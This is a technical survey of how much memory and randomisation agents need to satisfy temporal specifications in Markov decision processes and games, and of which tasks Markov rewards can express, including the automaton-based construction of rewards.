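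An agent can need less memory in an MDP than the tree indicates. For the specification "at least two of n labels infinitely often", the root has n children, one for each single label, so the agent needs n memory states in games. Casares and Ohlmann show that two are enough in graphs where the agent makes all the choices. Two are also enough in MDPs, because in each maximal end component with at least two labels, the agent can pick two states with different labels and alternate between them.

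### What the memory can read

The agent in this last example has to know which two labels matter in its current end component. A memory skeleton updates only on labels, so it cannot supply this information. Researchers call such memory chromatic because they think of labels as colours. General memory can also update on the environment's states and transitions.

With chromatic memory, no fixed number of memory states is enough for all n. Suppose the labels are on transitions and the skeleton has K memory states. Each label updates the memory by a function on these K states, and there are only K^K such functions, so if n is greater than K^K, two labels a and b must have the same effect. Now suppose the agent reaches a junction where it can take either a loop of K! transitions labelled a or a loop of K! transitions labelled b. Applying any function on K states K! times gives a state that another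 K! applications leave unchanged. After the first loop, the agent therefore always returns to the junction in the same memory state, so a pure policy takes the same loop forever and only one label occurs infinitely often.

Eryk Kopczyński conjectured that chromatic and general memory always need the same number of states. Casares disproved this for games, where chromatic memory can need exponentially more. But engineers can design chromatic memory before they know the environment. The bound C(k, ⌊k/2⌋) and the numbers from the Zielonka tree are for general memory, while a parity automaton is chromatic.

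### Computing the exact number

Before 2025, nobody knew whether an algorithm could determine how much general memory an arbitrary omega-regular specification needs in games without chance, even when the specification was a guarantee property. Casares and Ohlmann showed that an algorithm can do this when the specification is given by a deterministic parity automaton. They proved that deciding whether k memory states are enough is in NP, which means a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

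The proposed solution is another deterministic automaton for the same specification, with at most kn states divided into k groups. Silent transitions rank the states within each group from better to worse, and a computer checks that they do not make the automaton accept any new sequences. Each group corresponds to one memory state of the agent. An agent that knows only the group plans for the worst automaton state possible in it. For k = 1, this is the ranking that characterises memoryless specifications.

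The same method works for chromatic memory, where the problem is NP-complete and so probably has no polynomial-time algorithm. For general memory, a polynomial-time algorithm may still exist.

Casares and Ohlmann also bound the memory needed for the disjunction of two omega-regular specifications. If one needs k₁ memory states and the other k₂, their disjunction needs at most k₁ · k₂, provided that, for at least one of them, an acceptable sequence stays acceptable when any finite beginning is added. Some disjunctions need the full product. Without the condition, the bound can fail. For example, "the run starts with aa" and "the run starts with bb" each need no memory (one state), but their disjunction needs two memory states.

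These results do not carry over to MDPs. The courier's specification requires exactly one memory state in games without chance, but the robot needs two at its junction.

### Tossing a coin instead of remembering

At Randour's junction, a pure policy needs one bit of memory to visit both colours infinitely often. A memoryless agent can instead toss a coin at every visit, and it then takes each branch infinitely often with probability 1. The coin can be biased, as long as both branches have positive probability.

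An agent that alternates is guaranteed to see each colour on every second visit. An agent that tosses a fair coin misses a given colour on 20 visits in a row with probability about one in a million, and over an infinite run this happens again and again. It could also never see one of the colours, although the probability of this is 0.

In MDPs, randomisation can replace memory for every Muller condition. An end component is good if its set of labels is acceptable. In each maximal end component that contains a good one, the agent chooses a good component U. It heads for U and, once there, picks at random among the actions that are certain to keep it in U. It then visits every state of U infinitely often with probability 1, so exactly the labels of U recur. Outside these maximal components, the agent maximises the probability of reaching one of them. The resulting policy is memoryless and optimal.

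An opponent makes this harder, but Chatterjee, Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger proved in 2004 that if an agent can satisfy an upward-closed Muller condition with probability 1 in a stochastic game, it can do so with a randomised memoryless policy. A condition is upward-closed if adding labels to an acceptable set always gives another acceptable set. Examples are "each of k labels infinitely often" and "at least two of n labels infinitely often". Random moves sometimes produce labels that the agent was not aiming for, but these do no harm under an upward-closed condition.

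For other Muller conditions, an opponent can exploit the agent's lack of memory. Suppose an agent asks one of two colleagues for a report in each round, and the opponent decides whether that colleague delivers. The specification requires that either both colleagues deliver infinitely often or neither does. An agent with one bit of memory can satisfy it by asking the same colleague until a report arrives and then switching to the other. A memoryless agent asks each colleague with a fixed probability. The opponent can pick a colleague whom the agent asks with positive probability and let only that one deliver. With probability 1, that colleague delivers infinitely often and the other never does, which violates the specification.

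Horn determined how much memory randomisation saves for each Muller condition in games. The calculation uses the Zielonka tree as before, but counts all the leaves directly below an acceptable set as 1 in total. One memory state is enough for them because an agent that moves at random eventually exits each of the corresponding sets. In Horn's running example, which has four labels, a pure policy needs four memory states and a randomised one needs two. Randomisation saves no memory if the condition accepts runs in which none of its labels occurs infinitely often, as in the example with the two colleagues.

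Leaving a set by random moves may take a long time. In a game with |S| states, Horn's argument guarantees only that a suitable sequence of moves has probability above (2|S|)^(−|S|), which is about 10⁻³² for 20 states. The probability is far higher in many games, but in general an agent that saves memory by moving randomly may face long delays.

Horn's policies randomise their memory updates as well as their actions, which can affect how many memory states they need. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, compare finite-memory policies that randomise the initial memory state, the actions, the updates, or a combination of these. In a deterministic environment, a policy that randomises only its initial memory state can produce only finitely many runs, whereas one that tosses a coin at every step can produce infinitely many. Policies that randomise their updates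 together with either the actions or the initial state can reproduce the behaviour of all the others. When memory is unlimited, choosing a pure policy at random at the start is as powerful as randomising every action, by a classical theorem of Harold Kuhn.

### Where random choice falls short

Random choice is less useful when the order of events matters or when something must happen only once. In the check-before-release environment, suppose a memoryless agent checks with probability p at every visit to the hub and otherwise releases. If p is below 1, the agent eventually releases with probability 1, and it obeys the rule if and only if its first choice was to check, so it succeeds with probability p. If p = 1, it never releases, so it always fails. Raising p towards 1 brings the probability of success arbitrarily close to 1, but no value of p achieves it, so no memoryless policy is optimal.

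Getting close to perfect compliance takes many checks, because the average number is p/(1 − p). For p = 0.99, the agent performs 99 checks on average and still breaks the rule in one run out of a hundred. For p = 0.999, it performs 999 on average. An agent with one bit of memory checks once and never breaks the rule.

Randomising does not help with the consent rule, where every memoryless policy succeeds with probability 1/2. More generally, it cannot help a memoryless agent that makes each of its choices at most once per run. The probability of success is then linear in the action probabilities in each state, so the agent can replace each random choice with the best single action without doing worse. Randomising helps at the hub and at Randour's junction because the agent returns there and can choose differently the next time.

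For safety properties, a randomised memoryless policy can succeed with probability 1 only if a pure memoryless policy can too. Any violation is visible after finitely many steps, so a randomised policy that could produce one would do so with positive probability. A policy that succeeds with probability 1 therefore never produces a violation, whatever its random choices. The agent can pick any one action that the policy uses in each state and always take it. The same holds if the agent must never let an energy budget fall below 0. Chatterjee, Randour and Raskin (2012), in *Strategy Synthesis for Multi-Dimensional Quantitative Objectives*, show that randomisation does not help with such budgets even when there is no opponent.

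For some specifications about recurring events, random choice also cannot replace memory, because the order of events matters. One example is "from some point on, a and b alternate forever", in a state with one loop labelled a and another labelled b. A memoryless agent that chooses by tossing a coin will, with probability 1, repeat a label infinitely often and so fail, while one bit of memory is enough to succeed. The specification is not a Muller condition on a and b, because runs that satisfy it and runs that violate it can contain the same labels infinitely often.

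### Several specifications with separate thresholds

An engineer may want a separate probability threshold for each of several specifications. For example, a robot might have to reach each of two places, the laboratory and the workshop, with probability at least 1/2. Suppose it must choose one at the start and cannot come back. Every pure policy then reaches one place with certainty and never reaches the other, however much memory it has. A policy that chooses by flipping a fair coin meets both thresholds without any memory. Randour uses this example to show that an agent may need randomisation even when nothing in its environment is random.

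Other combinations need both memory and randomisation. Suppose a robot at a station can stay for another step or leave for good, and it must have a positive probability of staying forever and a positive probability of leaving. A pure policy does only one of these. A memoryless policy with a positive probability of leaving at each step eventually leaves with probability 1. The robot can meet both requirements by tossing a coin once at the start and remembering the result. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives an example of this kind with two Büchi conditions, either of which the agent could satisfy with probability 1 if it were the only requirement. In a similar example from *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2015), the agent has to remain in an end component with a probability between 0.1 and 2/3.

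Neither memory nor randomisation alone brings the robot close to meeting thresholds of 1/2 for staying and 1/2 for leaving. In the check before release, by contrast, randomisation alone can get arbitrarily close to certainty. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) reports that an agent with several average rewards may likewise need both memory and randomisation even to approximate the required values.

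If every threshold is 1, the problem reduces to a single specification, because an agent satisfies each of several specifications with probability 1 exactly when it satisfies their conjunction with probability 1. A pure policy with a parity automaton for the conjunction is enough. But if the specifications have separate thresholds below 1, the agent may satisfy one specification in some runs and another in the rest, and it has to divide the probability between them.

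For omega-regular specifications, an agent that can randomise still needs only finite memory to meet any combination of thresholds that some policy can meet. But the amount of memory can now depend on the MDP as well as on the specifications. One can find a suitable policy by taking the product of the MDP with an automaton for each specification, treating the good end components as targets, and solving a linear program to determine how to divide the probability among them.

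The agent can also confine its randomisation to the start of the run. Randour reports a theorem, proved with James Main, that an agent can achieve any attainable combination of finite expected payoffs by choosing at random among a bounded number of pure policies. The probabilities of satisfying d specifications are payoffs of this kind. For them, d + 1 policies are enough, because any point in the convex hull of a set in d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 points of the set. For the robot at the station, the two policies are "stay forever" and "leave at once".

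*Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) notes that it is not possible in general to minimise memory and randomisation together, so there is not always a single simplest policy. Even at Randour's junction, the agent needs either one bit of memory or a random choice. For environments that also contain an opponent, *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (2026) proves that, for some combinations of requirements, the agent only has to remember which states it has visited, though this can take exponentially many memory states. It is still an open question how much memory the agent needs if it must also satisfy a safety property with positive probability.

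## What can a reward on states and actions express?

Designers usually give a reinforcement learner its task as a reward rather than a specification. A Markov reward is a number R(s, a, s′) that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In a finite MDP, some pure memoryless policy earns at least as much Markov reward as any policy with memory. A designer therefore cannot use such a reward to enforce a specification that needs memory in that MDP, unless they redefine the states to record what the agent has to remember.

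### Why past rewards do not affect the best action

Suppose the agent maximises the expected discounted sum r₁ + λr₂ + λ²r₃ + …, where rₙ is the reward for step n and the discount factor λ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The Bellman equation for this problem is

v(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a)(s′) · (R(s, a, s′) + λv(s′)),

where the sum runs over all states s′. It has exactly one solution. We can approach it by putting any function in place of v on the right, computing the left side, and repeating. If two functions differ by at most d in every state, they differ by at most λd after one round, so all starting functions lead to the same limit.

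No policy can earn more than v(s₀) in expectation, even with unlimited memory. After n steps, take the discounted rewards so far and add λⁿ times the value v of the current state. This total starts at v(s₀), and by the Bellman equation its expected value never rises, whatever the agent does. As n grows, the added term shrinks to 0, so the expected sum of discounted rewards is at most v(s₀). If the agent always takes an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation, the expected total stays constant and the agent earns exactly v(s₀) in expectation. Choosing one such action for each state therefore gives an optimal policy that is pure and memoryless. The lecture notes *MDP Basics* call this result the fundamental theorem of MDPs and conclude that nobody needs to search through policies with memory.

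By the same argument, a policy, with or without memory, is optimal if and only if it takes only maximising actions after every history that it produces with positive probability. Any other action after such a history lowers the expected total, and the agent can't make up the loss later.

Past rewards don't affect the choice because they add the same amount to every possible future. They did affect it for the discounted budget, where the sum had to reach a threshold.

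Pure memoryless policies are also enough for the long-run average reward, by Gimbert's theorem. An older kind of proof uses discounting. An MDP has finitely many pure memoryless policies, so one of them is optimal for a sequence of discount factors λ that approaches 1. Along this sequence, the policy's discounted sum, scaled by 1 − λ, approaches its average reward. For any other policy, the average (or its lower limit, if the average doesn't converge) is no higher than the corresponding limit of its scaled discounted sums, so no policy does better. *Submixing and Shift-invariant Stochastic Games* (2014) credits Liggett and Lippman with a proof for games that uses policies optimal for all discount factors close to 1.

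Some ways of adding up rewards lack this property. *Discounting the Past* (2021) studies a sum in which the most recent reward counts fully and earlier rewards count less the older they are. An agent minimising the lower limit of this sum may need unbounded memory, even in a graph with no random transitions.

### Specifications that no Markov reward enforces

The existence of a pure memoryless optimal policy has an immediate consequence for specifications.

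**Theorem.** Suppose that in a finite MDP every pure memoryless policy satisfies a specification φ with probability at most c. Then for every Markov reward on the same states, discounted or averaged, some optimal policy satisfies φ with probability at most c.

The result holds because some optimal policy for the reward is pure and memoryless, so the assumption applies to it. At the desk with the two records, c is 1/2. In the check-before-release environment, c is 0, so for any Markov reward the designer chooses, some optimal policy is certain to fail.

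Under the theorem, some optimal policies can still succeed, because when two actions tie, a policy that chooses between them according to its history is also optimal. With a reward of 0 everywhere, for example, every policy is optimal, including the one that remembers the consent. But if a discounted reward makes it optimal to open each record exactly when there is consent for it, then both actions at the desk are optimal, and so is a policy that opens the wrong record every time.

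The table gives the lowest and highest probabilities that an optimal policy under a discounted Markov reward satisfies the specification in each of three environments from earlier sections.

| Environment | Maximising actions at the point of choice | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent at the desk | Only one of the two records | ½ | ½ |
| Consent at the desk | Both records | 0 | 1 |
| Check before release | Only "check", or only "release" | 0 | 0 |
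| Check before release | Both | 0 | 1 |
| Courier at the junction | Only parking, or only the corridor | ½ | ½ |
| Courier at the junction | Both | ¼ | ¾ |

For example, suppose the designer gives the courier a sensible-looking reward of 1 for each delivery and −x for a crash. In the corridor, the robot makes a delivery or crashes with equal probability, so the expected reward is (1 − x)/2 for entering it, ignoring discounting, and 0 for parking. The robot therefore always parks if x is above 1, even if it has delivered nothing, and always enters the corridor if x is below 1, even after a delivery. No value of x makes it park only after a delivery. For that, the designer would have to stop rewarding deliveries after the first, which requires a reward with memory.

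There is also a converse. If a pure memoryless policy π is optimal for φ in the given MDP, the designer can pay 0 for each action that π prescribes and −1 for every other action. Any policy that is optimal for this discounted reward takes the same actions as π after every history it can produce, so it satisfies φ with the same probability. A discounted Markov reward can therefore enforce a specification in a finite MDP exactly when some pure memoryless policy is optimal for the specification there. (The construction does not work for average rewards, because a finite number of wrong actions costs nothing on average.)

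This reward has little practical use, since the designer must know π before writing it. But the choice of states affects what a reward can express. Once the modeller splits the desk into two states, a reward of 1 for opening the record with consent makes every optimal policy comply with certainty. Likewise, for every omega-regular specification, some Markov reward on the states of the product MDP enforces it.

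### Allowed actions

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe exactly which sets of memoryless policies a reward can single out as optimal. Each such set is defined by a table that lists one or more allowed actions for each state, and it contains every policy, pure or randomised, that chooses only allowed actions. For any such table, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the rest makes exactly these policies optimal. Conversely, the optimal actions in each state under any reward form such a table.

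This explains the failure at the desk, where the table can allow record A, record B or both, but the consent rule needs an entry that changes with the history. Even a policy with memory is optimal only if it takes the maximising actions in that table.

Some tasks that need no memory don't fit into a table either. Skalse and Abate's example is "always go in the same direction". A policy that always goes north complies, and so does one that always goes east. If both are optimal, the table allows north and east everywhere, so a policy that goes north in some places and east in others is also optimal. The designer can make "always north" the only optimal policy, but cannot leave the choice of direction to the agent. A Markov reward also cannot require randomness, because if playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, so is playing rock every time.

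The condition assumes that a policy must be optimal from every state. If it only has to be optimal from the starting state, it may do anything in states it never reaches.

### Three notions of a task

The first systematic results on this question came from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice may think of the task in one of three ways:

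- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every acceptable policy must have a higher expected discounted reward from the starting state than every other policy. In the stricter version, all the acceptable policies must also be exactly optimal.
- **An ordering of policies.** The expected rewards must rank the policies as Alice does. She may leave some pairs unranked.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** The discounted sums must rank sequences of N states and actions as Alice does. She could prefer reaching the goal safely within thirty steps, for example, and otherwise accept reaching a subgoal within twenty.

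All policies here are pure and memoryless. For each notion, Abel and colleagues give an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses.

The main example is a task in which Bob must choose different actions in two states. Suppose every action leads to the other state. Let x₁ and x₂ be the total discounted rewards that Bob collects in the starting state if he always takes action 1 or action 2 there, and let y₁ and y₂ be the same totals for the other state. The acceptable policies are worth x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, and the unacceptable ones are worth x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. The two acceptable values have the same sum as the two unacceptable values, so the acceptable policies cannot both be worth more than both unacceptable ones. As with "always go in the same direction", the right action in one state depends on what the agent does in the other.

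In a second example, the only acceptable policy prescribes a particular action in a state that Bob never reaches. A policy that differs only in that state earns the same reward, so no reward can rank it lower.

A reward can express fewer tasks under the stricter version of acceptability, which requires every acceptable policy to be optimal. Suppose Bob has two actions in each of two states, and the only forbidden policy takes action 2 in both. If the three acceptable policies are all optimal, then action 2 is optimal in each state, so the forbidden policy is optimal too. But if Alice only wants the acceptable policies to be better than the forbidden one, she can give action 2 a lower reward than action 1.

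### Finding a reward by computer

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise report that there is none. A policy's expected discounted reward is Σ ρ(s, a) · R(s, a), where ρ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. Because this sum is linear in the reward, Alice's requirements become linear equations and inequalities in the unknown numbers R(s, a), which a linear program can solve.

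For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to compare each of them with the fringe, which contains the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because an agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing one state's action at a time without ever lowering its expected reward. If every acceptable policy has a higher expected reward than every fringe policy, such a path cannot leave the acceptable set, so it ends at an acceptable policy. A path that starts from an unacceptable policy must then pass through a fringe policy, so the unacceptable policy has no more expected reward than that fringe policy, and less than every acceptable one.

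The algorithms take polynomial time in the size of the environment and of Alice's task description. The description can be very long, since an environment with |S| states and |A| actions has |A|^|S| pure memoryless policies. The algorithms must also be able to use any number as a reward. Finding rewards that express an ordering of policies is NP-hard if the rewards must come from a fixed finite set, such as 0 and 1.

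If Alice knows that Bob will be in one of several environments, the algorithm can combine the constraints from all of them. But a task may have a suitable reward in each environment and no single reward that works in all of them. In Abel and colleagues' example, Bob should take action 1 in one state and action 2 in the other. In the first environment, action 1 keeps him where he is and action 2 moves him to the other state. In the second environment, the effects are reversed. The right policy therefore takes him to a different state in each environment, so no reward that depends only on the state works in both. A reward on actions would solve this task, but Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for such rewards.

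Their experiments ran the algorithm on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. The standard environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transitions, and each set contained two policies except when set size was varied. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of expressible sets fell as the sets grew larger and as their policies differed in more states. By Skalse and Abate's condition, if every policy visits all four states, two policies can be the only optimal pure memoryless ones if and only if they differ in exactly one state. Four states and three actions give 81 pure memoryless policies, and each differs from 8 of the other 80 in exactly one state, so a random pair has a one in ten chance of being expressible.

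Another experiment used a small grid with a goal and a fire, in which the agent slips sideways with probability 0.35. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under them, an agent next to the fire chose a safe direction and relied on slipping to make progress. Abel and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action from experience, for 250 episodes of ten steps, and repeated this 50 times. With the computed reward, the agents quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, they ended slightly short of an acceptable policy on average, because that reward favours different behaviour. The computed reward already contains a good deal of information about the desired policy, so the comparison isn't a fair test of learning speed.

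### Priorities, risk and possibilities

Skalse and Abate mainly treat a task as an ordering of all policies. A learner rarely finds an optimal policy in a complex environment, so Skalse and Abate want the reward to also rank imperfect policies correctly. By this standard, Markov rewards cannot express most tasks of three kinds.

Some tasks combine several rewards, for example one for safety and one for profit. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ordering of policies only if some weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ordering. This excludes "maximise the smaller of the two" and "maximise profit, provided that safety reaches a given level", except in degenerate cases. They point out that an agent maximising the smaller of two totals may need to know how much of each reward it has collected so far.

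Other tasks involve risk. A designer may prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has a higher expected value. Economists describe such preferences by applying a concave function to the total. Skalse and Abate show that a designer cannot reproduce the effect of that function by choosing a different Markov reward. If two rewards rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same way and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their discounted sums differ only by a positive factor and a constant.

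The third kind concerns what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the starting state". In any one environment, the designer can list the states from which return is possible and write a reward based on that list. But if the task really depends on what is possible, no single reward works in all environments. Skalse and Abate note that LTL does not help with such tasks, because its formulas describe only what happens in a run.

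A designer may also want safety to have absolute priority, so that no gain justifies any additional risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) proves that no single number can represent this preference. It requires two numbers, compared lexicographically: the agent first minimises the probability of an unsafe outcome, then maximises the ordinary reward among equally safe options. The agent still needs no memory. The paper proves that a pure memoryless policy is optimal if every component of the reward is discounted. Its model does not discount safety, but the earlier result on avoiding a set of states covers this case, because the safest policies are exactly those that minimise the risk at every step, and choosing among them is an ordinary discounted problem.

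Giving safety absolute priority is therefore a different goal from satisfying a specification that includes safety. A courier that puts safety first always parks at the junction, so it never crashes there, but it satisfies "never crash, and eventually deliver" with probability only 1/2. A courier with one bit of memory can reach 3/4.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. The results above seem to refute it, at least for Markov rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) instead determine the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

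They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. Four of their conditions are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The preference must rank any two distributions (completeness) and contain no cycles (transitivity). Mixing two distributions with the same third one must not change their ranking (independence). For any three ranked distributions, some mixture of the best and the worst must be as good as the middle one (continuity). A preference satisfies these axioms exactly when it ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility function u on histories.

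A fifth axiom makes the reward Markov. It requires each possible step t to have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1, so that placing t before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t). Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if it can be represented by a Markov reward and a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

Under the fifth axiom, an earlier step can weaken or erase a preference between two continuations but can't reverse it, because γ(t) cannot be negative. The consent rule violates this axiom because opening record A is better than opening record B if the previous step was consent for A, and worse if it was consent for B.

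Bowling and colleagues use their conditions to answer Abel and colleagues' examples. The task with the unreachable state distinguishes between policies that produce exactly the same histories, so they don't count it as a goal about outcomes. The task with different actions in two states violates the fifth axiom, because the first action reverses the preference between the later ones. Adding information to the state solves that problem.

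They also offer a more general defence, which needs only the four classical axioms if the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward for a step t after a history h is the increase in utility, u(ht) − u(h), and these increases add up to the utility of the complete history. The consent rule is then easy to express by giving the agent 1 if it opens a record for which there was consent, and 0 otherwise.

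The hypothesis survives under this defence, but the agent still needs memory. In the consent example, the expected reward (without discounting) equals the probability of success, so it is still only 1/2 for a memoryless agent at the single desk. When the reward depends on the past, the best action can depend on the past too, and the fundamental theorem no longer guarantees a memoryless optimal policy. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward may require complete memory of the history, which a limited agent or observer might not have.

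They discuss an example with the same structure as the desk. Chance first gives the agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses between further rewards of 0 and 1. If it wants a high total but dislikes variation strongly enough, it should choose the opposite of what it has already received. A memoryless policy cannot do this, and Bowling and colleagues conclude that no Markov reward has the same optimal policy. (Strictly, a reward that makes both choices equally good has that optimal policy among many others.)

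Others reject one of the classical axioms, or the use of a single number. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes the claim by Silver and colleagues that one number can represent the wide variety of goals an intelligent agent may have. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward excludes goals whose parts cannot be compared or measured on one scale, and recommends being open to other languages for goals. These objections are independent of the one about memory, because a run either follows the consent rule or does not, and a single number can represent that once the reward can depend on the past.

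Two replies from 2026 are closer to the question of memory. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward to a sentence whose meaning is a preference between policies. Several notations can have the same meaning, each with its own strengths. Markov rewards are convenient because an algorithm can solve the Bellman equation step by step. They list temporal logic as more expressive than Markov rewards while still permitting such algorithms. They also restate the 2021 theorem as saying that every environment has an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. This is too strong, because in an environment with one state, a reward can make any non-empty set of actions optimal.

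In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) asks how much information a modeller must add to the state when preferences depend on the past. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Haskell merges two histories if they end in the same environment state, every plan for the future is equally good after both, and this remains true after any further step that both share. Haskell proves that the merged histories form the smallest extension of the state that allows a step-by-step evaluation like the Bellman equation. For a specification, this is close to grouping histories by their residuals, which separates histories with consent for A from those with consent for B at the desk.

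## How can a temporal specification be turned into a reward?

A designer can turn an omega-regular specification into a Markov reward by adding an automaton's state to the state of the environment. The reward can then depend on the past, but only through the automaton state, which the agent sees. The standard construction has five steps:

1. Translate the specification into an automaton that reads the labels of the run.
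2. Form the product MDP, whose states pair an environment state with an automaton state.
3. Pay a reward for the automaton's accepting transitions.
4. Let the agent learn a memoryless policy for this reward in the product MDP.
5. Read the result as a finite-memory policy in the original environment, with the automaton's states as memory states.

A small program can run the automaton alongside the environment, update it after each label and pass its state to the agent. An ordinary learning algorithm can then treat each pair of environment state and automaton state as a single state, so the designer doesn't have to know the transition probabilities or write out the product in advance.

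### Check before release as a reward

The automaton for "no release before a check, and eventually a release" has the states "unchecked", "checked", "done" and "failed", and its accepting transitions are those into or within "done". The environment has a hub, a checking room and a final release state. The agent can reach eight of the twelve possible pairs of environment and automaton states. As before, the second entry of a pair is the automaton's state just before it reads the current label.

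| Product state | Action | Next product state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (hub, unchecked) | check | (checking room, unchecked) | 0 |
| (hub, unchecked) | release | (release, unchecked) | 0 |
| (checking room, unchecked) | return | (hub, checked) | 0 |
| (hub, checked) | check | (checking room, checked) | 0 |
| (hub, checked) | release | (release, checked) | 0 |
| (checking room, checked) | return | (hub, checked) | 0 |
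| (release, checked) | stay | (release, done) | 1 |
| (release, done) | stay | (release, done) | 1 |
| (release, unchecked) | stay | (release, failed) | 0 |
| (release, failed) | stay | (release, failed) | 0 |

The product splits the hub into two states, (hub, unchecked) and (hub, checked), which encode the one bit of memory. A memoryless policy on the product can therefore check in the first state and release in the second. In the original environment, this is the successful policy with one bit of memory. It receives a reward of 1 at every step from the fourth onward, for a discounted sum of λ³/(1 − λ). Every other pure memoryless policy on the product receives 0, because it either releases too early or never releases.

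No Markov reward on the original three states can enforce this specification. The new reward can because the automaton splits the hub into separate states, which a modeller could also have done by hand. The learned policy therefore depends on the automaton's state, which must still be supplied after training.

### Rewards from Rabin automata

In 2014, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues based a reward on deterministic Rabin automata, which recognise every omega-regular specification. Such an automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair (Eᵢ, Fᵢ), the run takes transitions in Eᵢ only finitely often and transitions in Fᵢ infinitely often. The designer picks one pair and gives a reward for each transition in Fᵢ and a penalty for each transition in Eᵢ. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1, then there is a pair for which every optimal policy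 also does, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) disproved this claim in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with a grid of four cells. The agent starts in one corner and can rest or go at every step. Going moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The agent must never enter the forbidden cell, which is diagonally opposite the start, and it must eventually stay forever in one of the two good cells, which are next to the start.

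An agent that goes once and then rests is certain to succeed. But the automaton has a separate pair for each good cell, and the designer has to pick one. If the agent lands in the other good cell, it has no incentive to rest there, so it sets off again and may enter the forbidden cell. For p = 1/2, whichever pair the designer picks, the policy that maximises the reward succeeds with probability 2/3.

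### Büchi automata that guess

A Büchi automaton avoids the choice between pairs because it has a single set of accepting transitions, and it accepts a run that uses them infinitely often. But deterministic Büchi automata cannot recognise some omega-regular specifications, such as FG c ("finally always c"). If one could recognise FG c, it would have to use an accepting transition whenever it read a long enough series of c's. Inserting a single step without c after each such series would then produce a sequence that the automaton accepts, although it violates FG c because the interruptions never stop.

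A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can recognise FG c by guessing when c begins to hold forever. It starts in a waiting state and may at any step move to a committed state, where each step with c takes an accepting transition and any step without c causes permanent failure. In the product, the agent makes this guess as part of its action. It doesn't need to know the future to do this, because it can head for an end component that contains only c-states, as in the proof for co-Büchi conditions, and commit on arrival.

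This automaton is limit-deterministic, meaning that each input allows only one transition once the automaton enters the part with the accepting transitions. Limit-deterministic Büchi automata can recognise every omega-regular specification, and Hahn and colleagues based their reward on them.

A memory skeleton updates only on labels, but an agent that guesses also uses the environment's state to decide when to commit, so it uses a different kind of memory. The product can also give the agent memory it doesn't need. For example, FG c never requires memory, but the policy the agent learns on the product still distinguishes "waiting" from "committed".

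Some automata have to guess things that no agent could know. *On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) gives a small example in which the specification accepts exactly two sequences, "a forever" and "a once, then b forever", and the automaton must guess which one it is reading when it sees the first a. The environment offers no choices and produces one sequence with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. Both sequences satisfy the specification, but the best guess is right with probability only 2/3. An agent trained on the product of this automaton and the environment would therefore underestimate what it can achieve.

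*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "good for MDPs" for automata without this defect. An automaton is good for MDPs if, in every finite MDP, the highest probability of an accepting run in the product equals the value of the specification. The probability in the product can never be higher, because the automaton accepts only sequences that satisfy the specification. All deterministic automata are good for MDPs. Limit-deterministic automata are not always good for MDPs. The automaton with the two sequences is limit-deterministic, since it makes only one guess, but it has the defect. The usual translations into limit-deterministic automata do produce ones that are good for MDPs.

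Games need stricter automata than MDPs do because an opponent could exploit a single wrong guess. Schewe and colleagues explain that a run in an MDP eventually settles in an end component, where the same choices keep recurring, so the automaton can have unlimited opportunities to guess correctly. Because of the stricter requirement, automata that are good for games may need exponentially more states than those that are good for MDPs. Schewe and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a Büchi automaton is good for MDPs is PSPACE-hard and can be done in exponential time.

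The choice of automaton also matters for learning, because the agent has to find the right guesses by trial and error. A standard translation can offer exponentially many ways to enter the automaton's deterministic part, and the agent cannot correct a wrong choice. In 2019, Hahn and colleagues therefore constructed "slim" automata, which have at most two options for each label. They also recommend "forgiving" automata, in which a run can recover from a wrong guess.

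### Rewarding probability instead of frequency

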